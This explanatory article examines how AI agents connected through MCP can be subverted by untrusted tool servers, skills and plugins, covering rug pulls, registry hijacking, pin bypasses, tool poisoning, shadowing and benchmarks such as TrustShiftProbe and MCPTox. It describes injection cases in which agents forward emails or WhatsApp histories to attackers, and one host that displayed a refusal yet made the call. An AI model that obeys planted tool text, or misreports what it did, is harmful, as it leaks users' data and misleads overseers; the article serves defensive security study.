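# AI agents that share their environment with untrusted software

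## What does it mean for an agent to share its environment with untrusted software?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. The tools are ordinary software functions that, for example, search a database, send an email or pay out money. The company that builds an agent usually writes only part of the software around it. The rest, written by other people, includes browser extensions, skills (installable packages of instructions), programs that supply extra tools, and anything else that runs on the same computer. Most of this software is probably harmless, but the people who run the agent often cannot vouch for it, and a hostile program can, depending on where it runs, make the agent act against their interests.

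Agents work in a loop. According to developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same structure in OpenAI's coding agent. The model only produces text. A separate program, the host application, sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. It then adds each result to the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step. The model gets no other information about its environment, so if someone changes a record before it enters the window, the model works from the changed record.

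For example, a shop might use an agent to handle complaints. The staff have told it to read new support tickets, check each one against the order, and refund the customers who deserve it. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model makes three tool calls. The first is for the ticket, which the host application fetches and adds to the context window. The second retrieves the order record, and the third issues a $40 refund and returns the payment system's confirmation. Someone on the staff also wanted the agent to keep notes on repeat complaints, so they connected a free note-taking tool they found online, though nobody at the shop knows who wrote it.

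### How the tools connect

The shop would probably make these connections over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in their release post for the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview divides MCP into three parts. The host application is the program the user sees. A tool server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host application that handles the connection to exactly one server, so the shop's host application runs three clients, one for tickets and orders, one for payments, and one for notes. Each server supplies a list of its tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and input specification. The host application merges these lists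 into a single registry and shows it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host application sends the call to the right server and returns the result.

The Model Context Protocol tries to keep servers apart. Under one of its design principles, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The note-taking server receives the notes that the model sends it, and the full history stays with the host application. This is a real boundary on the messages that pass between programs.

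Separating servers from one another does much less at the level of the model, because everything they send back ends up in one context window. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that tool descriptions enter the model's context as soon as the host application connects, so a server can influence the model before anyone has called it. This is known as tool poisoning. Tool names can also clash. According to the Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026), a tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so two servers may both offer a tool named "search", and host applications should not rely on a server's declared name to tell them apart.

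In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has access to customer records and reads tickets from strangers, and the note-taking server may well give it a way to send data out.

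The host application, and often a person clicking "approve", can stop a bad decision by the model from resulting in a payment. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), reports that human approval is the primary and often the only defence.

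### Local servers and remote servers

A tool server can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's, and the difference matters. Gaire and colleagues relay a complaint that people confuse the two and so misjudge what they have exposed.

A local server is a program that the user has installed. The Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers uses one that manages files as its example. The user lists the folders the server may access, but the guide warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The folder list is a setting passed to the server, so a dishonest server can ignore it unless something outside the server, such as a sandbox, restricts it.

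A remote server doesn't have a local program's access to the disk. It sees what arrives in requests and controls what it sends back, but its operator can change it at any time. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that a remote operator can rewrite tool descriptions without any action by the victim, while a local package needs an update that the user must install. The user then has at least a chance to inspect the update, though Schneider thinks few people do. That chance is smaller than it looks, because a local program can contain the changed behaviour from the start and activate it later without an update.

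### Untrusted content and untrusted software

A support ticket and a note-taking server can both carry prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) distinguishes the two cases by what the attacker can do. Someone who plants text in tickets, emails or shared documents has no access to the agent or its settings, so the attack works only if the model reads the text and follows it. Someone who controls a tool server can also plant text for the model to read and, if the server is local, run code on the user's machine.

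A server can also count calls, behave well while the shop tests it, and change later, whereas a ticket's text stays the same each time the agent opens it. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this behavior. Its hostile server returns honest results at every step before some step N, and altered results from step N onward. Setting N to zero makes the server hostile from the start. With any later N, a check before deployment covers only the honest phase. The attack exploits the assumption that a tool that has behaved well will continue to do so. The attacker needs to control only one connected server, and needs no access to the user's instructions, other servers' traffic or the model's hidden reasoning.

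Across the models they tested, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. The defence the researchers propose, which compares a server's later answers with its earlier ones, still let 42.7% succeed. Five of the nine attack types aim only to make the agent give a wrong answer or none, and an agent with a single source for a stock price can't reasonably be expected to catch a false one. The 69.5% includes these attacks, so it isn't the rate at which secrets were stolen, and the thefts in the benchmark were simulated anyway.

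### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard account of how a ticket with no permissions of its own can move money. It tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates source code, to record statistics on how people used the language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name to the compiler. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

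Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. Checking for the billing file by name would not protect the other sensitive files. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters", carries authority from each, and has no way to specify which authority to use for which file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

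The compiler's permission to write in its home directory is an example of ambient authority. For an agent's neighbours, the term means permission a program has only because of the account it runs under, whatever its task. A local note-taking server needs to write notes, but if it runs under the shop manager's account, it can also open the manager's tax returns. Errico and colleagues observe that MCP tools often have more ambient authority than they need.

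The refund agent fits Hardy's pattern closely. It holds the shop's authority to pay, and it reads text from people who have none. If the text of a ticket leads the model to request a refund, the payment server receives a well-formed request from an authorised agent, much as the operating system received one from the compiler. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe agents on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in the same terms. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect. Tymshare could add a command with which the compiler stated whose authority it was using, though Hardy thought this a clumsy patch because some programs soon needed more than two authorities. A model has no dependable way to do this, and MCP's maintainers accept that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email.

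The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* can mislead readers because it uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense than Hardy's. There, the term refers to a fault that lets an attacker exploit a user's earlier consent to an intermediary server to get access the user never approved. Hardy's broader sense is more useful for agents.

### Four places a neighbour can sit

An attacker does not always need to confuse the agent. That depends on where the hostile software sits, and there are four main positions.

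| Position | Can read | Can alter | Can impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context window (a ticket, or a tool server's descriptions and results) | A ticket reads nothing; a tool server sees the inputs the model sends it | What the model does next | The user, or another server's tool |
| In the same application (a plugin or extension) | Whatever the application exposes to add-ons, at worst the whole conversation and its passwords | Text on its way to the model, tool calls on their way out, what the user sees | The host application itself |
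| Elsewhere on the device (another program under the same account) | The account's files, including settings, logs and keys | Those same files | A legitimate client of a local tool server |
| Beneath the agent (operating system, hypervisor or cloud operator) | All memory and storage, unless special hardware protects it | The same | Any program, file or device the agent relies on |

A single program can hold two of these positions at once. The note-taking server puts text in the context window wherever it runs, and if it runs locally, it is also a program on the device.

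An attacker who can put text in the context window can try to exploit the agent's authority. A dishonest customer wants a refund on an order that never arrived, or never existed. The author of the note-taking server might want the customer records, which the server could easily receive because the model is supposed to send it text. Neither can issue the refund or copy the records directly, so both need the model's cooperation, and the model may well refuse.

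A plugin inside the host application depends much less on the model. The host application runs the policy checks and approval prompts, so a plugin that runs inside it without further isolation can bypass them. Whoever controls such a plugin might try to change the amount or recipient of a refund after the manager has approved it. The model would have made no mistake, and anyone who reviewed its reasoning would find nothing wrong. How much a plugin can do depends on the application. Browsers, for instance, run each website in its own restricted process (site isolation) but give extensions broader permissions.

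Another program on the same device may be able to use the agent's keys and tools without going through the agent. The Model Context Protocol guide shows that Claude Desktop, a popular host application, keeps its setup in an ordinary file that lists the servers to start at launch and sometimes includes keys to outside services. Its logs are ordinary files too. A program running under the same account can normally read these files, and if they contain a payment key, it can use that key to issue refunds. Such a program may also be able to talk to the tool servers directly. The protocol's maintainers warn in their security guidance that other processes on the machine may be able to reach a local server, and they recommend a type of connection that only the client can use.

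Software beneath the agent has the most power. A hypervisor, the layer that lets several virtual machines share one computer, can ordinarily read everything inside each of them. If the agent works for a shop, a corrupt employee of the cloud company, or an intruder who has broken into it, would more likely want the whole customer database or the payment credentials of every shop on the machine than a $40 refund. The usual defense is hardware that blocks the operator's access to the virtual machine, together with remote attestation, which is signed evidence of which code is running inside.

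The more power an attack gives the attacker, the less likely it is. An attacker can get text into the agent's context window just by writing a ticket that the agent reads, while taking over a hypervisor is rare and expensive.

### What the shop has to trust

In security engineering, the trusted computing base of a security claim is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the claim fails if the component fails.

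Suppose the shop claims that its agent refunds only customers who deserve it. The base for that claim includes the processor, the operating system, the host application, the ticket and payment servers, and the model's judgement. It also includes the note-taking server, even though that server has nothing to do with refunds, because its text is in the context window that the model bases its decisions on. The staff member who connected the server almost certainly did not think of doing so as a change to the payment system.

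Which components must be trusted depends on the claim. Suppose the payment company refuses any refund above $100, and enforces this on its own computers under a setting that the agent's credentials cannot change. Then the claim "no single refund exceeds $100" holds even if the model, the host application and the note-taking server are all hostile. But this claim is much weaker, because it would still be true if the agent issued a thousand wrongful refunds of $40.

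## How does untrusted software get into an agent's environment?

Usually the user installs it. To find the note-taking tool, the shop's staff member probably searched a registry, which is a public catalogue of tool servers or skills, and chose an entry with a sensible name and plenty of downloads. To install it, they copied a few lines of settings into the host application. Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, get plugins in a similar way. A plugin is a package that can bundle skills with tool-server settings. After installation, the host application loads the software every time it starts and may fetch a newer version without notifying anyone. Someone could check the software at any of these points, but most checks happen early, on a version that the agent may never run.

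### What a registry listing proves

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 tool servers from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are only indexes. Each entry gives a name, a description and a link, and the files are hosted elsewhere, 99% of the time in a public GitHub repository. The other two, Smithery and the JavaScript package registry npm, host the files themselves.

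Some registry listings still pointed to GitHub accounts that their owners had deleted or renamed. GitHub eventually lets other people register the name of a deleted account, so a stranger could take over the old address and inherit the listing. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 pointed to account names that were free to claim. When an owner renames an account, GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one. That forwarding ends if somebody else claims the old name and recreates the repository, and Li and Gao found 304 cases where this was possible. Both weaknesses come from assuming that a link still leads to the person who first submitted it.

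These 516 listings were open to hijacking, but the study reports no actual takeovers. AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026), says that repository takeovers affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. Both numbers are AIR's own, and the company sells security products for agents.

An attacker might also get a server owner's credentials. The registry mcp.so lets owners post example settings, and Li and Gao found GitHub access tokens in nine of 5,659 examples. Five still worked in July 2025, and anyone who copied one could have rewritten that owner's server. They reported this to mcp.so and got no reply, but when they collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired.

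Package names are an unreliable guide too. On npm, the researchers found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in a prefix or suffix such as "mcp". In about four-fifths of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these overlaps are probably innocent, since several people may well write a tool server for the same service, but users can't easily tell which package is official.

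Li and Gao then ran their own scanner, MCPInspect, on the code behind the four indexes. It flagged 833 servers as exploitable, meaning that an input chosen by the model could reach a sensitive operation such as running code or querying a database. The rate was 4.4% on mcp.so and 1.2% on MCP Store. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found four false alarms. Most of the flaws appear to be careless mistakes, but they matter because an attacker who can steer the model can choose the input.

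MCPInspect found suspicious tool descriptions in only 18 servers, and most of those were demonstrations, including one that its author built to teach people about insecure servers. The true number is probably higher. MCPInspect looked for combinations of words from prepared lists and for labels designed to catch a model's attention, so it would miss a hostile description written in ordinary prose.

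### Whether host applications check the model's choices

In the second part of their study, Li and Gao tested whether host applications check the tool calls that a model returns. They connected three coding tools (Cursor, Windsurf and Cline) and Claude Desktop to servers they had written, then compared logs of the model's tool calls with what the host application did. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these models, Claude Desktop could run only Claude Sonnet 4, so there were ten pairings of application and model. They ran each test five times per pairing.

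In the simplest test, two servers offered tools with the same name, and Cursor called whichever came first in its list, even if the model had picked the other. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classed it as a functional issue, and the study does not report a fix. None of the four applications checked the model's request against the current list of tools before trying to make the call, so a model that found a removed tool in an old conversation could still request it, although the call would fail.

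The test of tool poisoning was more worrying. Some of the hostile descriptions tried to make the model use the host application's built-in tools, for instance to read a private file. This worked in all five runs for seven of the ten pairings. The other three pairings all used GPT-4o, and the attack succeeded in 80%, 40% and 20% of their runs. Claude Desktop was the only application that blocked any calls, and it sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

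Five runs are enough to show that an attack is possible, and Li and Gao say they are not estimating how often it would succeed. The attacker in these tests already had a server connected. By default, the applications ask the user to confirm each call, so the attack goes unnoticed only if the user has switched on automatic approval or clicks through without reading. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but the host applications would still have the flaw of leaving the decision to the model.

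### Changes after approval

Even if someone at the shop read the note-taking server's code and descriptions before approving it, the server's author can change them the next day. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of internet-facing tool servers, describes it as a server altering the meaning of its tools after the user has consented. It works because host applications fetch descriptions again when they restart, and the ones Li and Gao tested did not validate the new descriptions. Some common settings also make the computer download the newest version of a package at every launch.

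Nobody seems to know how common rug pulls are. *Exposed by Design* notes that the work that formalised the attack had no large-scale data. The security firm Bishop Fox does cite a real case, in which postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email, turned malicious after a clean history.

A skill's behavior can change without any edit to its files if its instructions send the agent to a web page. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company wrote a skill that offered to build marketing pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill told the agent to follow setup documentation at an outside address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

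At first the address led to the genuine documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent could do.

AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No one outside the company has confirmed this, and AIR was launching a marketplace of vetted skills at the time, so the number deserves some suspicion. The method is easier to verify because the skill file was still online three months later. Hoppe (2026) examined it in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found no malicious line. Each instruction was good practice for software that changes often, and only the address was wrong. Anthropic had already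 warned in its documentation that skills which fetch outside pages are risky because the content can change after vetting.

An honest developer can still publish a skill that points to a scam site. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that some web addresses developers had used as stand-ins in examples now send visitors to scams, and 349 skills still cite them.

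Criminals used a slower version of the same idea in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August, traces a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical organisation name. Three days later skills.sh was listing the copied skills, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July, when the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, the attacker added a setup document that led agents to fetch and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys.

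By 2 August the registry's counters for this family of skills had passed 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of unique users, and it does not know how many victims there were. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skill files were clean. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but users have to delete installed copies themselves, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. The article also notes that Zenity sells agent security and used the case to promote a scanning tool.

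The same attacker published two packages containing the stealing program on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the hostile skills lasted three weeks. People have been looking for malicious code on PyPI for years, and both packages contained some. The harmful part of the skills was a few lines of setup instructions in a secondary document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip.

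### When a pinned version changes anyway

The obvious defense against a rug pull is to pin the software by fixing the exact version to install. For plugins, the pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of one snapshot of the code. A reviewer approves the snapshot, the marketplace records its hash, and the agent should install only that snapshot.

In September 2026 AIR reported that four leading coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, had been requesting a plugin's pinned snapshot without checking that they received it. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. An attacker had to control the plugin's repository, whether as its original author, as a later owner or through a stolen account. They could then make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a correct install. The victim did not have to click anything, and the attack worked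 even if the marketplace was honest.

The fix is small. The agent has to check what it has downloaded against the pin and stop if the two don't match (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). AIR told all four companies about the problem in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages as they stood on 27 September, with the following results.

| Coding agent | Fix | What the company's pages show |
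|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Version 2.1.179, in June | Release notes do not mention the fix; Anthropic confirmed it to AIR |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified in August | The list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None reported | No entry describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product |

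Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four. It also quotes GitHub's documentation for Copilot, which describes a pinned install as immune to later changes in the repository's branches. A customer who read that page would have had no reason to check. The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw, not a count of those attacked.

Even when a package stays pinned to one version, the pin may not cover its dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, or their dependencies in turn. James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight found that one tool server, pinned to a fixed release, had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handles encryption, while the server's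 own version number and settings stayed the same. The server's developers had supplied a file fixing the version of every dependency, but the program that launched the server ignored it.

Corelight found drift here, but Zorz mentions no hostile code in any of the 15 sets. A hijacked release of a dependency may be available for only minutes or hours, but a computer that rebuilds its software every couple of days might still pick it up. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, also from a vendor, describes an attack that compromised 18 npm packages, including indirect dependencies of the official MCP software kit for TypeScript.

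Corelight then reviewed 35 tool servers from its own lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installs or rebuilds the server. The sample is small and not random. Lagermann notified the maintainers or the services that distribute the servers. One company that runs an exchange for agents changed its review process, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

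Corelight also tried a stricter method on five servers, fixing the version of every dependency and turning off automatic updates. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their packages always matched the list from the day of installation. This seems to prevent drift, but it also means missing security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have fetched that day.

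### What scanning can establish

A scanner checks a package for patterns that the scanner's makers consider dangerous. A clean result means only that the scanned copy matched none of those patterns at the time. Scanning has some value, as the quick detections on PyPI suggest, but current scanners for tool servers and skills are unreliable, both missing malicious ones and flagging harmless ones.

Scanners miss many malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test of the scanner mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers that the researchers had generated, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The scanner detected four, all with poisoned descriptions. According to *AgentBound* (2025), Invariant Labs had introduced mcp-scan that April to catch tool poisoning and rug pulls. Most of the twelve kinds of attack may therefore have been outside its main purpose, and a user who sees "no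 issues found" is unlikely to know that.

Scanners also raise too many alarms. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners called 96.89% of servers risky and the researchers judged the signals unreliable. A label that applies to nearly every server doesn't help the shop choose a note-taking tool. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the registry ClawHub and found a security issue in 37% of them. People who reviewed the results found malicious instructions in 76 of the skills, or about 2%.

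An attacker can run the same scanners in advance. Trail of Bits got past several of them three weeks before AIR did, and concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes. Better patterns would help against careless attackers, but not against a page that changes after the scan, unless the scanner follows the link and keeps rechecking the page.

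### What signing, pinning and curation can establish

A digital signature proves that someone holding a particular key approved a package and that nobody has altered the package since. The key holder may still be dishonest or may have stolen the key. Proof of a publisher's identity has the same limit. In May 2026, a poisoned version of Nx Console, a code editor add-on, carried a verified-publisher badge (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). AIR could have signed its test skill, and the signature would have stayed valid throughout the experiment because the skill file never changed.

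Signatures still help people notice changes. *MCP04:2025*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends watching for altered hashes and signatures in installed packages. Someone then has to find out whether the change was a repair or an attack, because a signature can't show which it was.

A pin that the agent checks proves that today's code is the code someone reviewed, but any flaw the reviewer missed is still there. A pin also doesn't help against a program written to turn hostile later, as in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' benchmark, because every copy matches the pin. With a remote server, the shop can pin very little. It can store the tool descriptions it approved and compare them at each connection, but the server's operator can change what the tools do without changing the descriptions. Remote attestation could reveal such a change, but few tool servers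 are likely to offer it.

Curated registries add a person or company that decides what to admit. They can remove things quickly, as Vercel and GitHub did after Zenity contacted them. They have been less effective at screening what they admit. AIR's skill got into its marketplace through the ordinary process and then benefited from the marketplace's stars. Attackers can also target a central registry itself. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Supply Chain Risk* (2026) mentions a flaw in Smithery that exposed credentials controlling more than 3,000 hosted tool servers, so one break-in could have affected all of them, however carefully each had been reviewed.

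More software may soon pass through shared channels. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and tool-server settings, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). A common format should make it easier to build one good checking tool for every agent, but also easier to write one hostile plugin that works on all of them.

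Bishop Fox recommends that organisations run an internal registry, with staff treating every community package as untrusted, reviewing it, pinning its version, and reviewing it again before moving to a newer one. This is probably the best available option for local software because it checks each update as well as the first installation. It needs people with the skill and time to read code, so it is practical for a bank but not for a small shop.

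## What can one hostile tool server do to the rest of the agent's tools?

If the shop's note-taking server is hostile and got past every check, it can affect refunds even though the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives it no way to call the payment server's tools. It can do this because the model reads text from both servers and is authorized to use both.

A server can supply text to the model in three places. The model reads tool descriptions when it plans what to do, the notes on each tool's inputs when it fills them in, and the tool's results after a call. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, libraries that developers use to build host applications, and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

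Trail of Bits describes the model as a relay between servers that the protocol is supposed to isolate. A hostile server does not need a connection to a payment server if it can get the model to make the request, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

Researchers call tool poisoning "shadowing" when one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. Trail of Bits calls the attack "line jumping" because a description takes effect before anyone has called the tool. A single hostile description can be an example of tool poisoning, shadowing and line jumping. If the note-taking tool's description contained a false rule about refunds, the model might follow that rule even if it never called the note-taking tool.

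MCP's safety principles assume that a tool is harmless until the user agrees to call it. Trail of Bits disproved this with a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. The tool's description made false claims about the operating system, which led the model to add an unsafe file permission change to every command. The change let every account on the machine read and alter the files in the user's home folder. The applications and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the description while using other tools. Trail of Bits's post gives no success rate.

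### The WhatsApp demonstration

The security company Invariant Labs introduced the terms tool poisoning and shadowing in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). Its researchers connected the coding tool Cursor to a trusted email server and to a hostile server whose only tool added numbers. That tool's description contained an instruction about email. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else, and showed the change only in the details of the tool call.

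Six days later, the company published its better-known demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025). The user has connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server, which can read and send messages, and to a second server that offers a fact of the day. The fact tool has a harmless description when the user approves it. The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description with new instructions for using WhatsApp, and the host application does not tell the user. (This is the rug pull from the previous section.) The next message the agent sends goes to the attacker with the user's chat history attached, even if the model has never called the fact tool.

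The attack broke the assumptions that an approved tool stays the same and that a tool's description affects only that tool. It worked only if the user had installed the hostile server, the chat history was already in the context window, and the outgoing message was approved. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the agent was reading the messages as the user. A sandbox around the hostile server wouldn't have helped either, because the server only supplied text. Invariant Labs showed that the attack worked in Cursor, but it did not count successes and failures, and its post does not report a fix.

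In a second experiment, the researchers removed the hostile server and had a stranger send the user a WhatsApp message containing the injected text. This also worked, and the agent leaked the user's contacts, but it was harder to achieve. Invariant Labs suggests that training may have taught models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context window. If that is right, the developer of the note-taking server has a better chance of steering the shop's agent than a customer who writes a ticket. This explanation is only a guess from one set-up, but it matters for interpreting the companies' own test results, which mostly concern hostile content.

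### Tools that offer to help other tools

A hostile tool can interfere with another tool without giving the model anything that looks like an order. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) studied tools that get into a task by offering a plausible service to another tool. For example, LangChain's YouTube search tool expects the search terms and the number of results in one comma-separated string. The researchers wrote a second tool that offered to prepare this string. Agents called it before each search, so it could replace the search terms.

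In the first step, called hijacking, the hostile tool gets itself included in the sequence of calls. It can then harvest data that other tools have produced, or pollute the data they receive or return. One test tool, presented as an address checker, received the user's current location as an input. Another, presented as a validator of financial data, raised every share price by 10%. These attacks depend on the model trusting a tool's description of when it is useful.

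To measure how common the problem was, the researchers built Chord, a program that writes a hostile tool to target a given tool and tries it on a test agent. They collected 281 tools from the public repositories of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and could run 66 of them. Most of the others needed paid accounts or complicated set-ups. Chord used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and made five attempts with the hostile tool placed before its target and five with it placed after.

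| Attack | Tools affected, out of 66 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 50 | 75% |
| Harvesting | 48 | 72% |
| Polluting | 45 | 68% |

A tool counts as affected if at least one attempt succeeded, so these percentages are not the chance that any one attack works. Still, among the tools that Chord could hijack, the median success rate was 100% when the hostile tool ran first. Polluting was less reliable, although in one run it turned a request for Netflix's share price into a request about Nike. The researchers were measuring whether an agent that uses these 50 tools would also accept a hostile helper, so the results don't mean that the tools themselves are faulty in the usual sense.

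Li and colleagues then tried four existing defences on a sample of ten tools. When the hostile tool ran first, hijacking succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and between 60% and 77% of the time with one. Harvesting in the same position succeeded 49% of the time with no defence and between 50% and 59% with one. With only ten tools, much of this variation is noise, but none of the defences clearly worked. One scans tool results for injected instructions, and the hostile tools returned only plausible data. The most useful defence removed tools that the task did not seem to need. It sometimes removed the genuine tool as well, and the researchers could get past it by rewording the hostile tool's description.

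The researchers reported the problem to LangChain and LlamaIndex, but the paper does not describe a fix. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current agents. The researchers think models with stronger reasoning are usually more susceptible because they are better at seeing how a helper tool might fit into a task, but the paper gives no figures for this.

### Servers that return false results

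*TrustShiftProbe*, a benchmark by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, tests agents against a server that turns hostile after an honest phase. It has 360 tests, with ten tasks for each of nine attack types in each of four areas of work. The researchers ran it on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The agent had only one server connected, so most of the tests measure how well a server can mislead an agent about the server's own data.

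The attacks' success rate averaged 69.5% but varied widely by type. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong company or code repository, the agent accepted it 90.6% of the time. When the server reversed the meaning of a result, for example from "in stock" to "out of stock", the attack worked 87.9% of the time. Attempts to make the agent fetch secrets from outside the server's job succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the model. The success rate for collecting secrets in small pieces over many calls ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

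Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the main danger is quiet sabotage of the agent's work rather than a takeover of the agent. This seems right for explicit instructions to steal, but it fits less well with two of their attack types, in which the server removed labels that marked data as private and the agent then disclosed the data. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time, with no suspicious instruction for the model to refuse.

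Their explanation for the high success rate is less convincing. They say that a model would refuse the same manipulation far more often on the first call, and conclude that the server's honest phase made the model less wary. But they report no results for a server that was hostile from the start, which they would need to support this claim. A simpler explanation is that the agent had no other source to check against. If the shop's note-taking server falsely reports that a customer has already had two refunds, the model has little reason to doubt it, even on the first call.

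The honest phase can even help the defender, because the researchers' defence needs honest early answers to compare against. That defence wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses. It did little to stop attacks that returned genuine data for the wrong item. These still succeeded 74% of the time, because such data is consistent and correctly formatted. Catching them would require a second source, such as the shop's own order database.

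The tasks in all four areas involve looking up information, so no test led to lost money or merged bad code. An agent that acts on false data could do more damage, but the benchmark does not measure how much.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

MCPTox was the first systematic benchmark of tool poisoning. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), it contains 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers and 353 real tools, and most of the 20 agent set-ups tested did badly. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%. MCPTox counts an attack as successful if the model outputs the harmful tool call, whether or not the call is executed.

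Shaikh and Montaruli ran the agents' tool calls. They gave each agent a harmless user request, a legitimate server with five file and web tools, a hostile server with a poisoned tool, and a folder containing a fake secret. They also ran a server that stood in for the attacker's and recorded anything sent to it. They tested 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, and one called OpenAI's API directly. After they excluded errors and combinations that could not run, 9,215 tests remained. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them (22.9%).

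The attacks counted as "succeeded" varied in seriousness. In 255 tests the fake secret reached the attacker's server. In another 487 the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In most of the remaining 1,371 the agent called a tool on the hostile server, which recorded the call and returned a placeholder. In 290 of them the agent opened the secret file and went no further. The 255 confirmed thefts are probably an underestimate, because a real hostile server would have received whatever those tool calls contained.

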